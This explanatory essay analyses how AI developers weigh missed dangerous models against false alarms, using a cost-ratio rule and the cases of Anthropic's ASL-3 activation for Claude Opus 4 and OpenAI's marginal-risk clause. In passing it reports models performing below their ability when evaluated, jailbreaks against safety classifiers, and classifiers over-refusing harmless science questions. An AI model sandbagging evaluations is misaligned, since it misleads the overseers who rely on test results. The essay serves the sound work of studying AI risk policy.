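# Weighing the costs of missed dangerous AI models against false alarms

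## Missed dangers and false alarms, and how their costs set a threshold

A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability at which an AI developer must add safeguards to a model, delay it or withhold it. Dangerous abilities are those that could contribute to large-scale harm, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or breaking into the computers that run a power grid. Many leading developers have set such thresholds in public documents called frontier AI safety frameworks. Twelve companies published or updated a framework in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a government-commissioned review of the science (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

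A miss is a dangerous model that the developer treats as harmless, and a false alarm is a harmless model that the developer treats as dangerous. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms, and raising it does the reverse, so setting it requires a judgment, stated or not, about how bad each error is. A common argument is that a miss does so much more harm than a false alarm that developers should set thresholds low and accept the false alarms. Critics reply that false alarms help less careful competitors, frustrate users and damage credibility. Governments face a similar problem, which Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". Because capabilities change quickly and evidence about risk arrives slowly, acting early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for proof can leave society exposed.

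### How a test leads to a safeguard

Developers look for dangerous abilities with evaluations. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a technical report from an industry body, defines an evaluation as a structured test of what a model can do in a given domain. The least demanding method is to compare a new model with an older one that was safe enough to release. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology questions, for example, the developer can usually stop there. If it scores higher, the developer can test whether it removes a bottleneck. Experts may think, for instance, that a lack of laboratory skill keeps novices from making a weapon, and the test then measures whether the model can supply that skill. The most demanding method simulates the threat. Novices attempt a stand-in for the main steps of a weapons project, some with the model and some without,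 and the developer measures how much the model raises their success rate.

A threshold written in words has to be turned into a number before a model can be tested against it. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the usual procedure. Developers define the level of ability at which misuse could occur, map it to a measurable score, and treat a model below that score as needing no safeguards against that misuse.

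A safeguard is any measure that makes it harder to turn a model's ability into harm. Tighter security can stop thieves from copying the model. A classifier, which is a smaller AI system, can check requests and answers and block or reroute those it flags as risky. The developer can also limit who gets access. Some consequences are much heavier than safeguards. In the frameworks that Bengio and colleagues tabulated, OpenAI's "High" level called for safeguards and security controls, while its "Critical" level called for a halt to further development until the safeguards and controls met a stricter standard. Meta's "High" level ruled out release. The trigger is the evidence or decision that puts such consequences into effect.

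A model's abilities are only a proxy for its risk. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) note in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that harm also depends on how many people want to misuse a model, how skilled they are and how well society has prepared. In principle they would prefer to limit risk directly, for example by capping the rise in the probability of a given attack, but they judge current risk estimates too unreliable for that. They recommend using risk estimates to help set capability thresholds, then basing decisions mainly on those thresholds. They also warn that companies tend to ask whether an ability *could* lead to disaster and neglect how likely that is, which can make thresholds too strict.

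### Four outcomes, and a separate kind of error

Let S be the cost of acting on an alarm and H the harm a dangerous model does without safeguards. If the safeguards work perfectly, there are four possible outcomes.

| | The developer acts | The developer does not act |
|---|---|---|
| **The model is dangerous** | Correct alarm: cost S | Miss: cost H |
| **The model is harmless** | False alarm: cost S | Correct clearance: no cost |

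All four concern a model, but public argument often confuses errors about a model with errors about a single request. Suppose that a model really can help to build a pathogen, the developer adds a classifier, and the classifier wrongly blocks a student's question about vaccines. The alarm about the model was still correct. If a developer instead guards a harmless model with a filter so precise that no user ever notices it, that is still a false alarm. Some tests measure errors about requests. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) audited eight test suites, including XSTest, which measures how often a model refuses 250 safe prompts. A bad score on XSTest shows that a safeguard is crude and adds to S, but not whether the model needed guarding.

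### The rule

Suppose that after the tests the developer puts the probability that the model is dangerous at p. Acting costs S whatever the truth turns out to be. Doing nothing costs H with probability p and otherwise nothing, so its expected cost is pH. Acting is cheaper when S < pH, which gives the rule:

act when p > S/H.

If S = 1 and H = 1,000, figures chosen only for illustration, the developer should act whenever the probability of danger exceeds 0.1%. The developer should therefore guard even a model that is 99% likely to be harmless, because leaving it unguarded has an expected cost of 10 and guarding it costs 1.

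The loss from each error is how much worse it is than the right choice. A false alarm loses S, the amount spent on safeguards, because the right choice would have been to spend nothing. A miss does H in harm, but the right choice would still have meant spending S on safeguards, so the net loss is H − S. With these figures, a miss is 999 times as bad as a false alarm, so the rule is to act when the odds of danger are better than 1 to 999.

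Weather forecasters use the same ratio to decide when a precaution is worth taking, and medicine has used a version of it for decades. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) describes Pauker and Kassirer's original model, in which a doctor treats when the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + B/C), where B is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and C is the net harm of treating a healthy one. Substituting H − S for B and S for C reduces the expression to S/H. (A later form divides by how well the treatment works; the equivalent here is S/(eH), where e is the share of the harm that acting prevents.) *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* explains that a doctor who treats at a 5% chance of disease is in effect rating an untreated case as 19 times worse than an unnecessary treatment. The threshold depends on the treatment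 as well as the disease. In examples from *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, clinicians may treat malaria on modest suspicion because it kills quickly, but want near certainty before they start chemotherapy.

### Where the probability comes from

The rule needs a value for p, and evaluations give a poor estimate of it. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, treat testing as the search for a lower bound, in which testers rate a model by the most dangerous thing they have got it to do. On this account the rating can fall short of the truth but never exceed it, so every error is a miss or a late detection. If tests have a constant sensitivity k, the chance of missing a model that lies a distance d beyond the threshold is exp(−kd), so testers are most likely to miss models that have only just crossed it. With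 k = 1, testers would miss a model half a unit over the threshold 61% of the time and a model two units over 14% of the time.

False alarms happen because tests measure only a proxy for danger. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reports Righetti's point that a model that fails a dangerous-capability test is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous, since answering questions about biology is far from helping a non-expert make a weapon. Failing is reassuring only if the testers drew out everything the model could do. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concludes that current tests cannot in general rule out a harmful capability, and Bengio and colleagues report experiments in which models performed below their ability when evaluated.

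Kaur calculates that a clean test result is weak evidence of safety when the harm is rare. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. A model that gives a harmful answer once in 100 prompts has only a 0.5% chance of getting through all 520 without one. The chance rises to 59% for a model that does so once in 1,000 prompts, and to 95% for once in 10,000. Kaur then uses the same cost rule to set how much evidence is enough. A regulator who starts from even odds and rates an unsafe release as 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay needs evidence strong enough to shift the odds a hundredfold. Telling an unsafe model from one with half its harm rate then takes 915 clean prompts if the unsafe model's harm rate is one in 100, and 92,097 if it is one in 10,000.

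Running more prompts is an expensive way to get stronger evidence. A red-team campaign, in which skilled testers attack the model and adapt as they go, can do far better if it succeeds much more often against dangerous models than against safe ones. In Kaur's illustration, a campaign succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. When it fails, the odds that the model is dangerous fall ninefold, as much as they would with about 4,400 fixed prompts at a harm rate of one in 1,000. A campaign that succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 85% of safe ones is nearly worthless, despite its high success rate.

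Until tests improve, a developer can allow for their weakness. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends reading results as lower bounds and keeping conservative safety margins. A safety margin is a range of probably harmless cases that the developer treats as dangerous, which reduces misses but increases false alarms. Koessler and colleagues would use wider margins for more severe and irreversible harms.

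### Barnett's fire alarm

Choosing how wide the margin should be means choosing a cut-off for a noisy measurement. Peter Barnett's "fire alarm" model illustrates this with a building's sprinklers, which have to respond to particles in the air. Both smoke and dust raise the reading. The distributions of readings from fires and from dust overlap, so any cut-off will miss some fires and sometimes set off the sprinklers when there is only dust.

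Barnett writes down the expected cost of each possible cut-off and finds the lowest. In the notation used here, with b for the base rate (the share of all models that are dangerous), the best cut-off is the score at which

(likelihood of that score from a dangerous model) ÷ (likelihood of that score from a harmless model) = (1 − b)/b × S/(H − S).

The right-hand side depends only on the base rate and the cost ratio. The table applies the formula with S = 1 and H = 1,000. It assumes that scores for dangerous and harmless models follow bell curves of equal width, with centres two standard deviations apart.

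| Base rate | Required likelihood ratio | Harmless models that raise an alarm | Dangerous models missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.1 | 56% | 1.6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 16% | 16% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 1.6% | 56% |

At a base rate of 1 in 100, the developer should act even on a score that is ten times as common among harmless models as among dangerous ones. Among 1,000 models, the alarm would sound about 566 times, and about ten of those alarms would be correct. A well-placed cut-off can therefore produce a record in which 98% of alarms are false, so such a record does not by itself show that the cut-off was wrong. The cost ratio alone does not determine the best cut-off. In the bottom row, a miss is still 999 times as bad as a false alarm, but dangerous models are so scarce that the best cut-off misses more than half of them.

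Nobody knows the base rate for frontier AI, so Barnett also tested the effect of misjudging the odds of disaster. He varied the ratio of disaster cost to precaution cost from 1 to 100,000 and the odds of disaster from one in 1,000 to near certainty, and let the decision-maker misjudge those odds by a factor of 20 in either direction. Across those settings, underestimating the odds could do much more damage than overestimating them, most of all for unlikely, very costly disasters.

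The reason is that each mistake has a maximum cost. At worst, someone who overestimates danger acts every time, which costs S per model, and someone who underestimates it never acts, which costs bH per model on average. In the top row of the table, bH is 10, and underestimating the odds twentyfold costs about 1.9 per model, while overestimating them twentyfold costs about 0.2. In the bottom row, bH is 0.1, and overestimating is the worse mistake, costing about 0.2 compared with about 0.02 for underestimating. Barnett's result supports erring towards caution wherever the base rate times the harm exceeds the cost of acting, so the dispute about AI depends on a quantity that no one has measured.

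### The asymmetry argument

The case for low thresholds combines this arithmetic with some claims about AI. Its premises are:

1. A miss is catastrophic, so H is far larger than S.
2. A miss cannot be undone.
3. A false alarm is cheap.
4. Acting on the alarm prevents the harm.

If all four hold, a developer should act on a small probability of danger without waiting for proof. Applying safeguards because the developer cannot rule out danger is called precautionary activation. Under the S/H rule, this is justified whenever the remaining probability of danger exceeds S/H.

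The threshold depends mostly on H, which is also the hardest quantity to estimate. Some regulators are stricter than the S/H rule. Koessler and colleagues cite the Dutch nuclear industry, where an accident that kills ten times as many people must be a hundred times less likely. Under S/H, ten times the harm lowers the threshold only tenfold. Defenders of low thresholds need H to be very large but finite, because if it is effectively infinite, S/H is zero, every model sets off the alarm, and there is no reason to run evaluations.

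The formula counts only the size of each loss, not whether it can be reversed. Irreversibility is a further reason to wait for more evidence. A developer can lift a safeguard next month if the model passes better tests, but nobody can recall a model that strangers have copied or bring back the victims of an attack. This difference is smaller for long delays, because the developer cannot recover the lost months.

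How much is lost to a false alarm depends on the response it triggers. A filter on a narrow band of virology questions may take little away from users, while withholding a model denies them everything they would have gained from it. If S rises from 1 to 100 while H stays at 1,000, the threshold for acting rises from 0.1% to 10%. A slight suspicion can therefore justify adding a filter without justifying a cancelled release. A framework that assigns light measures to low probabilities and heavy ones to higher probabilities fits this arithmetic better than a single low threshold for every measure.

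### What the rule takes for granted

The derivation assumed that one developer made a single decision about one model and that nobody else reacted. Real developers face a new model every few months, and rivals and users respond to what they do.

It also involved one decision-maker who bears all the losses. Bengio and colleagues note that many harms from AI fall on third parties, which weakens a company's incentive to prevent them. A company that counts only its own share of H will calculate a higher S/H than society would.

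If acting against a possibly dangerous model would prevent only half of the harm, the probability of danger needed to justify acting is twice what it would be if acting prevented all of it. Acting may prevent very little if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model anyway.

Finally, the calculation assumes that a false alarm doesn't make later alarms less believable. It counts only S for each of the roughly 556 false alarms in the top row of Barnett's table and omits K, the credibility a developer may lose each time it warns of a danger that is not there.

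## Claude Opus 4 in 2025: safeguards switched on without proof of danger

In May 2025 the AI company Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, then its most capable model, under safeguards it had never used before. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had not determined whether Opus 4 needed the safeguards, but it could no longer rule that out. This precautionary activation allows a rough estimate of S, the cost of acting on an alarm, because Anthropic published figures on the safeguards.

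The safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), have two parts. The deployment safeguards make it harder to get help with weapons from the model, mainly through classifiers. The security safeguards protect the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone needs to run a copy. A model requires both if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and deploy them.

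### How doubt counted towards acting

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) laid down the order of decisions. Staff first asked whether a new model was notably more capable than the last one they had tested fully. If it was, they had to make a case that it was unlikely to reach the threshold. The case had four parts:

1. a map of the most likely and most harmful routes to misuse;
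2. tests giving strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills;
3. a demonstration that testers with a realistic attacker's resources could not draw those skills out, even from a version without trained refusals;
4. an informal forecast of whether further training or better prompting would change the results before the next round of tests.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then judged the case. If they rejected it, the company had to treat the model as though it had crossed the threshold, apply ASL-3, and check that the model did not need the stricter ASL-4.

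A serious gap in the case that Opus 4 was harmless was enough to switch on the safeguards, without proof that it could help build a weapon. Anthropic foresaw in a footnote that models might spend a substantial period in this position, neither shown to be close to the threshold nor cleared.

A developer who acts only on proof of danger could use the same threshold and the same tests and reach the opposite decision. Suppose testers put the probability that a model is dangerous at 30%. A developer who must be 90% sure of danger before adding safeguards will leave them off, while one who must be 95% sure of harmlessness before leaving them off will add them. Under the S/H rule, the first treats a false alarm as nine times as bad as a miss, and the second treats a miss as 19 times as bad as a false alarm. Requiring proof of danger implies that a false alarm is worse than a miss, which is a strange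 view if the harm is a pandemic, even though the requirement can pass for scientific caution.

Anthropic did not put a percentage on any of this. Its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) concedes that there are no solid real-world statistics on the risk that AI helps someone make such weapons, so the company could not have calculated S/H. Instead, it decided in advance which way to err when in doubt.

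Anthropic also went further than its policy demanded. Its previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was far enough below the threshold to be released under the older ASL-2 safeguards, but it had improved somewhat on tasks that stand in for biological weapons work. After that launch, Anthropic decided to release its next most advanced model under ASL-3 even if it had not yet established the need. It wanted the protections ready early and expected to find faults in them. Because Anthropic made this decision before reaching a final verdict on Opus 4, the case is a less clear example of a test result triggering safeguards.

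### What the tests found

Most of the tests in the model's system card, the technical document Anthropic published with it, were "rule-out" tests, in which a low score clears the model. "Rule-in" tests, which would show that a model has crossed the threshold, are harder to run because they usually need trials with people.

In the most direct trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The table compares Opus 4 with Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model from the same generation.

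| Test | Anthropic's line | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon-planning trial, score relative to internet only | acceptable up to 2.8×; significant added risk from 5× | 2.53× | 1.70× |
| Virology task 1, over five attempts | cleared below 50%; crossed above 80% | 83% | 55% |
| Virology task 2, over five attempts | cleared below 50%; crossed above 80% | 72% | 63.5% |
| Weapons questions answered better than experts | 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |

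Opus 4's result on the planning trial was within the acceptable range, and every participant made critical errors. Anthropic still judged the result too close to the threshold to clear the model, which was reasonable with groups this small. The internet-only group averaged 25% and the Opus 4 group 63%, each plus or minus 13 points. If the internet-only average had been 20%, the ratio of the two averages would have been above 3. Results looked worse for Opus 4 on the virology tasks and better on the weapons questions. Deloitte's specialists reported substantially increased risk in some parts of the weapons pathway, but also mistakes that would have caused many attackers to fail.

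Anthropic released Sonnet 4 under ASL-2, so in May 2025 the rule still led to different safeguards for the two models. But Sonnet 4's virology scores also fell in the middle zone, where Anthropic's scheme called for more evaluation. Anthropic was reassured that the model stayed below the 80% threshold on those tasks, which is closer to requiring proof of danger. Sonnet 4's weaker results in the planning trial and with outside experts supported the decision, but Anthropic applied the burden of proof less uniformly than its written scheme described.

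Some of the tests could no longer rule out danger in any model. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that most public multiple-choice biorisk benchmarks had saturated, with models scoring near the maximum and well above human experts. Even Claude 3.7 Sonnet had beaten the experts' average on a test of practical virology. When a test is saturated, a policy that requires ruling out danger keeps safeguards on, while a policy that requires proof of danger leaves them off.

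Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, defended the choice in an interview with TIME. He said the company was not claiming to know that the model was risky, but wanted to "bias towards caution" when it could not exclude the risk (Perrigo, *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*). He said this was because of the scale of the possible harm, since most things a terrorist could do might kill ten or a hundred people, while COVID had killed millions.

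### What the safeguards cost

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes an early classifier of this type that resisted thousands of hours of attack but refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chatbot, far too much for practical use. Anthropic's researchers then trained on a wider range of harmless requests, adjusted the cut-offs for refusing and used a smaller model as the classifier. On a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the new version raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about one conversation in 260. It added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

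Those figures come from classifiers that guarded an older model against questions about chemical weapons. The classifiers on Opus 4 at first covered only biological weapons, and Anthropic described their computing overhead only as "moderate". Guesses at the overhead in the post *Claude 4 You Safety and Alignment* and its discussion ranged from about 1% to perhaps 10%.

An average over all traffic also doesn't show which users are most affected. Anthropic tested how quickly it could retrain a classifier against newly discovered jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards). Retraining cut the success rate of later attacks from 11% to 0.53%, but it also raised the share of harmless graduate-level science questions, mostly in biology, that the classifier flagged, from 17.9% to 21.5%. False alarms can therefore be a daily nuisance to a biologist even if someone drafting emails hardly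 notices them. Anthropic offered exemptions to organisations it had vetted, which replaces some blocked requests with paperwork.

The security half of the safeguards involved more than 100 new controls. Anyone at Anthropic who needed access to the weights had to get a second person's approval, and the company began to limit how fast data could leave its secure systems, because stealing the weights would mean moving a very large file. Security or related tasks occupied 5.2% of employees, near the bottom of the 5% to 10% range that the policy expected. A company with valuable secrets would want much of this anyway, so the alarm accounts for only part of the cost.

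Later classifiers needed much less computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that first screens traffic with a lightweight detector, which monitors the model's internal activity as it generates text. The detector passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier. In a month-long trial on live traffic from December 2025, the system flagged 0.05% of requests. That figure includes harmful requests, so the share wrongly blocked was smaller. The previous generation had already reduced refusals to 0.073%, and the main gain was in computation, which fell to 3.5% of that generation's level. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the remaining overhead at about 1% of the cost of running the model.

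Under the S/H rule, a filter that costs a tenth as much is worth adding at a tenth of the probability that the model is dangerous. The filter also has to work, though not perfectly. Anthropic estimated that an effective, publicly known jailbreak would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. If attackers got full help on those days and none on the others, e, the share of harm that acting prevents, would be at least 0.8. That raises the threshold for acting by at most a quarter, which is small compared with the uncertainty in H.

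These burdens stayed small partly because Anthropic chose a narrow target. It interpreted its own standard as requiring significant obstacles on the most likely routes to a weapon, and rejected a reading that would cover every conceivable route and impose a disproportionate burden. The numbers therefore support turning on a narrow filter as a precaution, but they don't apply to broader filters such as those on Claude Fable 5 in 2026.

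### The zone of ambiguity

Anthropic (2026) reviewed the experience in February 2026, when it announced version 3.0 of its policy, which also removed its commitment to pause. It had been able to apply ASL-3 alone and "at reasonable costs". But the policy had largely failed in its second purpose. Anthropic had hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, the evidence would help persuade other companies and governments to act too. Its models had entered what it called a "zone of ambiguity". They passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those results were not enough to argue that it was high. Anthropic concluded that its own uncertainty made "a weak external case" for action across the industry.

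The two purposes need different amounts of evidence. A company spending its own money on a cheap filter can reasonably act on a small probability. A competitor or legislature that has to bear its own costs will want to know how large the probability is, which "we could not rule it out" does not indicate.

Anthropic had looked for better evidence. A laboratory pilot in 2024 had only eight participants and found no benefit from AI. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) announced that the company was co-sponsoring a larger study. In its February review, Anthropic described the results of an extensive laboratory trial as ambiguous. This was probably the trial published six days earlier in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026).

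Hong and colleagues gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that together stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Half had only the internet, and the other half also had the leading models of mid-2025 without safety classifiers. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence of tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, though not by a statistically significant margin, and almost every intermediate step was reached by more people with AI than without it. Pooling the results, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

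The trial's result is negative if the burden is to prove danger, since AI did not help more people finish. It does not prove harmlessness, however, because the best estimate of the boost from AI is above 1× and a boost of 2.6× remains plausible. The upper end of that range is close to the 2.8× that Anthropic had treated as acceptable in its planning trial, although that trial measured marks for a written plan and this one measured success at a laboratory bench.

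Screen-based tests would have produced more alarming results. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology problems from about 5% to over 17%. Laboratory trials test the real danger more directly, but they are slow. The 2025 trial was published nearly six months after it ended, and by then, as Anthropic complained, developers had released more powerful models.

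Other companies also sometimes acted on doubt. In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent, a version of its chatbot that can browse the web and carry out tasks, as "High" in biological and chemical capability. It did this as a precaution and said it lacked definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI defines "High" as meaningful help for novices in creating known threats. Zach Stein-Perlman points out in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that this wording does not specify how many novices must benefit, so it could be 0.01% of them or all of them. The definition also does not specify whether a model should count as "High" when the evidence is uncertain, so OpenAI's caution came more from a decision about one product than from a written rule about the burden of proof.

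Precautionary activation has another weakness if testing never resolves the uncertainty. At launch, Anthropic said it might remove the protections if further testing showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold. Nine months later, Anthropic was still using and improving its ASL-3 protections. If each new model is more capable and the available tests can no longer show that any of them is below the threshold, a policy of keeping safeguards on until danger is ruled out will apply them to every frontier model. That may be the right response, but activation would then provide little information about which models are dangerous.

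### Whether a miss can be undone

The argument for low thresholds assumes that a miss cannot be reversed, which was only partly true of Opus 4. Anthropic kept the weights and served the model online, so it could change or withdraw it at any time. Under its policy, if the company found that a model needed ASL-3 and could not apply it at once, it could block certain answers or switch to a weaker model for one subject. If that was not enough, it would replace the model with one below the threshold.

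Stein-Perlman, a critic of AI companies' safety policies, considers biological and cyber misuse relatively low-stakes for models that companies serve online, because a company can "undeploy" a model that people are clearly misusing. He thinks small-scale misuse will probably happen, and people will notice it, before any large-scale misuse occurs.

Responding only after misuse appears works best for harms that build up gradually, such as fraud or a run of minor break-ins. It works less well for a pandemic, where the first visible misuse may be the catastrophe. Anthropic's account of the threat gives some support to both sides of the argument over this approach. It expected a novice to need dozens of answers over weeks or months, which leaves time for monitoring to catch the misuse. But it admitted that someone might get a usable plan quickly and carry it out without further help, in which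 case withdrawing the model would not stop them.

The option to withdraw the model can still raise the threshold for acting. In the earlier example, where S = 1 and H = 1,000, noticing the misuse in time to prevent nine-tenths of the harm would reduce the harm from a miss to 100 and raise the threshold from 0.1% to 1%. If the developer noticed too late to prevent any harm, the threshold would stay at 0.1%. Noticing misuse in time depends on monitoring, which is itself a safeguard that someone has to pay for.

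Anthropic cannot withdraw a model from someone who has stolen its weights, and the thief can run it without classifiers or monitoring. ASL-3's security measures are partly meant to keep withdrawal possible by preventing such theft. They are aimed at criminals, terrorists and ordinary insiders, but not at the most capable state attackers.

A developer that publishes a model's weights deliberately gives up the option of withdrawing the model later. In July 2025 OpenAI was about to publish the weights of a model for anyone to download. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the release for more safety tests because "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back", as he wrote in a post reproduced in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Hits Pause on Its Meta Killer* (2025). The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) quotes Aidan Clark, who led the research,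 making the same point: "This one can't be deprecated." OpenAI released the model in two sizes on 5 August (Goldman, 2025, *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*), about three weeks later than planned.

Developers of open models also lack the less burdensome option of switching on safeguards as a precaution. Anthropic's policy notes that its ASL-3 standard may be difficult or impossible to meet once weights are public, because users can remove the safeguards by retraining the model. A developer can delay an open model, withhold it or remove dangerous knowledge before release, but cannot add a classifier later and expect everyone to use it. Both H and S are therefore likely to be higher than for the same model served online. A three-week delay for more testing is worthwhile because the release cannot be reversed.

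### Warning levels below the threshold

The threshold itself is also open to objection because it describes an end result, a person making and deploying a weapon, that no ethical experiment can test from start to finish. Testers have to infer that result from evidence about knowledge, planning and individual laboratory steps. They need convincing evidence about nearly the whole process to conclude that a model has crossed the threshold, but can conclude that it has not by pointing to one weak or uncertain part. Thresholds of this kind therefore tend to produce findings of "not crossed", even when everyone acts in good faith.

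A model's failure to help with one essential step can justify clearing it, since a weapon that fails at that step does not work. But an attacker may be able to buy the missing skill or learn it elsewhere, and the testers may not have brought out everything the model can do. For Opus 4, Anthropic offset this bias toward clearance by requiring that the danger be ruled out, and it did not accept participants' critical errors as enough. The problem remained at higher thresholds. In 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 fell short of its threshold for help with novel biological and chemical weapons, and added protections against that danger anyway. That was cautious, but outsiders could not have predicted it from the threshold.

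One proposed remedy is to keep the existing thresholds as red lines and add warning levels below them. Each level would be tied to a bottleneck the developer can measure, such as how long novices take to complete a laboratory step or how much expert correction they need. The developer would commit in advance to a response at each level. Partial evidence would then count towards stronger safeguards, and a developer that didn't strengthen them would have to explain why.

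Anthropic's 2025 policy already had a similar checkpoint for AI that automates AI research, which was the ability to carry out a wide range of software tasks lasting two to eight hours. The company aimed to have ASL-3 security in place, or nearly so, by the time a model reached it. A biological version could measure performance on a single step, such as growing cells. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, AI made no visible difference to how many people finished the core sequence, but people with AI succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. A warning level based on that step might have been triggered when an end-to-end threshold would not.

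Warning levels would also produce more false alarms, because many models that make one step easier will never enable the whole chain. That is tolerable if the early levels trigger only minor measures, such as a narrow filter or a further trial. Someone would still have to decide how large a speedup matters, but they would do so before seeing the results.

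## Safety policies that loosen when competitors do not wait

Anthropic could turn on its safeguards for Claude Opus 4 regardless of what its rivals were doing, because a narrow filter had few drawbacks. Delaying or withholding a model has bigger drawbacks, because customers can go to a competitor, and so can anyone planning an attack. Competitive displacement happens when a careful developer holds back and users, revenue or influence move to less careful ones. OpenAI in 2025 and Anthropic in 2026 adopted policies that let them take fewer precautions when competitors do not wait.

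### How displacement changes the rule

If a rival will supply the same ability anyway, holding back a dangerous model prevents only a share e of the harm. The developer pays S and the rest of the harm still happens, so acting has an expected cost of S + p(1 − e)H. Doing nothing costs pH. Acting is cheaper when

p > S/(eH).

With S = 1 and H = 1,000, the cut-off is 0.1% if holding back a model prevents all of the harm and 1% if it prevents a tenth. The case for a low cut-off is therefore weaker when a developer thinks nine-tenths of the harm will happen regardless, but that developer should still hold back a model with a 2% chance of being dangerous.

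But S may also grow, because a developer that waits for months can lose revenue, staff and influence over how the industry behaves. The table shows how likely danger must be before holding back is worthwhile, with H still at 1,000.

| Share of harm prevented (e) | S = 1 | S = 10 | S = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 0.2% | 2% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 1% | 10% | 50% |
| 0.01 | 10% | never | never |

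If e is 0.1, a developer can justify releasing a model with a 50% chance of being dangerous only if it believes that holding back would cost at least 50, a twentieth of the cost of the catastrophe. If the catastrophe is a pandemic, lost revenue will be far less than that. Lost influence might be enough if the developer's presence at the frontier makes everyone else's models safer. Most of the argument for release therefore depends on a company's estimate of its own good influence, which outsiders can hardly check.

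In the worst case, a pause moves users from a well-guarded model to a poorly guarded one and adds to the harm. Then e is negative, and no probability of danger would justify the pause. But if a company's lost influence matters because rivals' models then do more damage, the company should count that damage in either S or e, not both.

### OpenAI's adjustment clause

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company may not release a model with "High" capability until its safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm, which means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A short section on "marginal risk" makes an exception. Another developer might produce a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can rigorously confirm that this has happened, it may lower the safeguards it requires in that area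 of capability, on these conditions:

- it judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- it publicly acknowledges the change;
- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

OpenAI's public summary, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), mentions only a rival that releases such a system. The full text also covers a rival that has developed one without releasing it, although attackers can do much less with an unreleased model.

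The condition about overall risk restates in words the displacement argument that removing a safeguard adds little harm if e is tiny. This reasoning is sound for one company at a time, but if five developers each conclude that their own contribution is too small to matter, together they can add a great deal of risk. The requirement to stay more protective than the rival also doesn't set a fixed minimum. If the rival's safeguards are negligible, OpenAI could meet the requirement with safeguards only slightly better, and the least careful developer would in effect set the standard for everyone with a similar clause.

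Rivals' behaviour can also affect OpenAI's decisions even when it does not invoke the clause. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders, considers the "baseline risk from other deployments" whenever it judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. It makes a recommendation, which the company's leadership can accept or reject. A careless competitor could therefore influence a release decision even if OpenAI announced no change to its requirements.

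### Anthropic reverses the default

Until 2026 Anthropic described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. That commitment had exceptions too, and they widened, according to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research organisation GovAI. In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a bad actor scaling up so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. From the policy's second version, it was enough that another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act. By 2025 its exception looked much like OpenAI's.

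Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and would lower them only if competitors did not adopt similar ones. Under this version, it starts from weaker commitments and will strengthen them if others do the same or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic kept its existing ASL-3 protections and promised to maintain them whatever its competitors did. But it moved stricter measures, such as security strong enough to stop a state from stealing a model's weights, to a list of recommendations for the whole industry.

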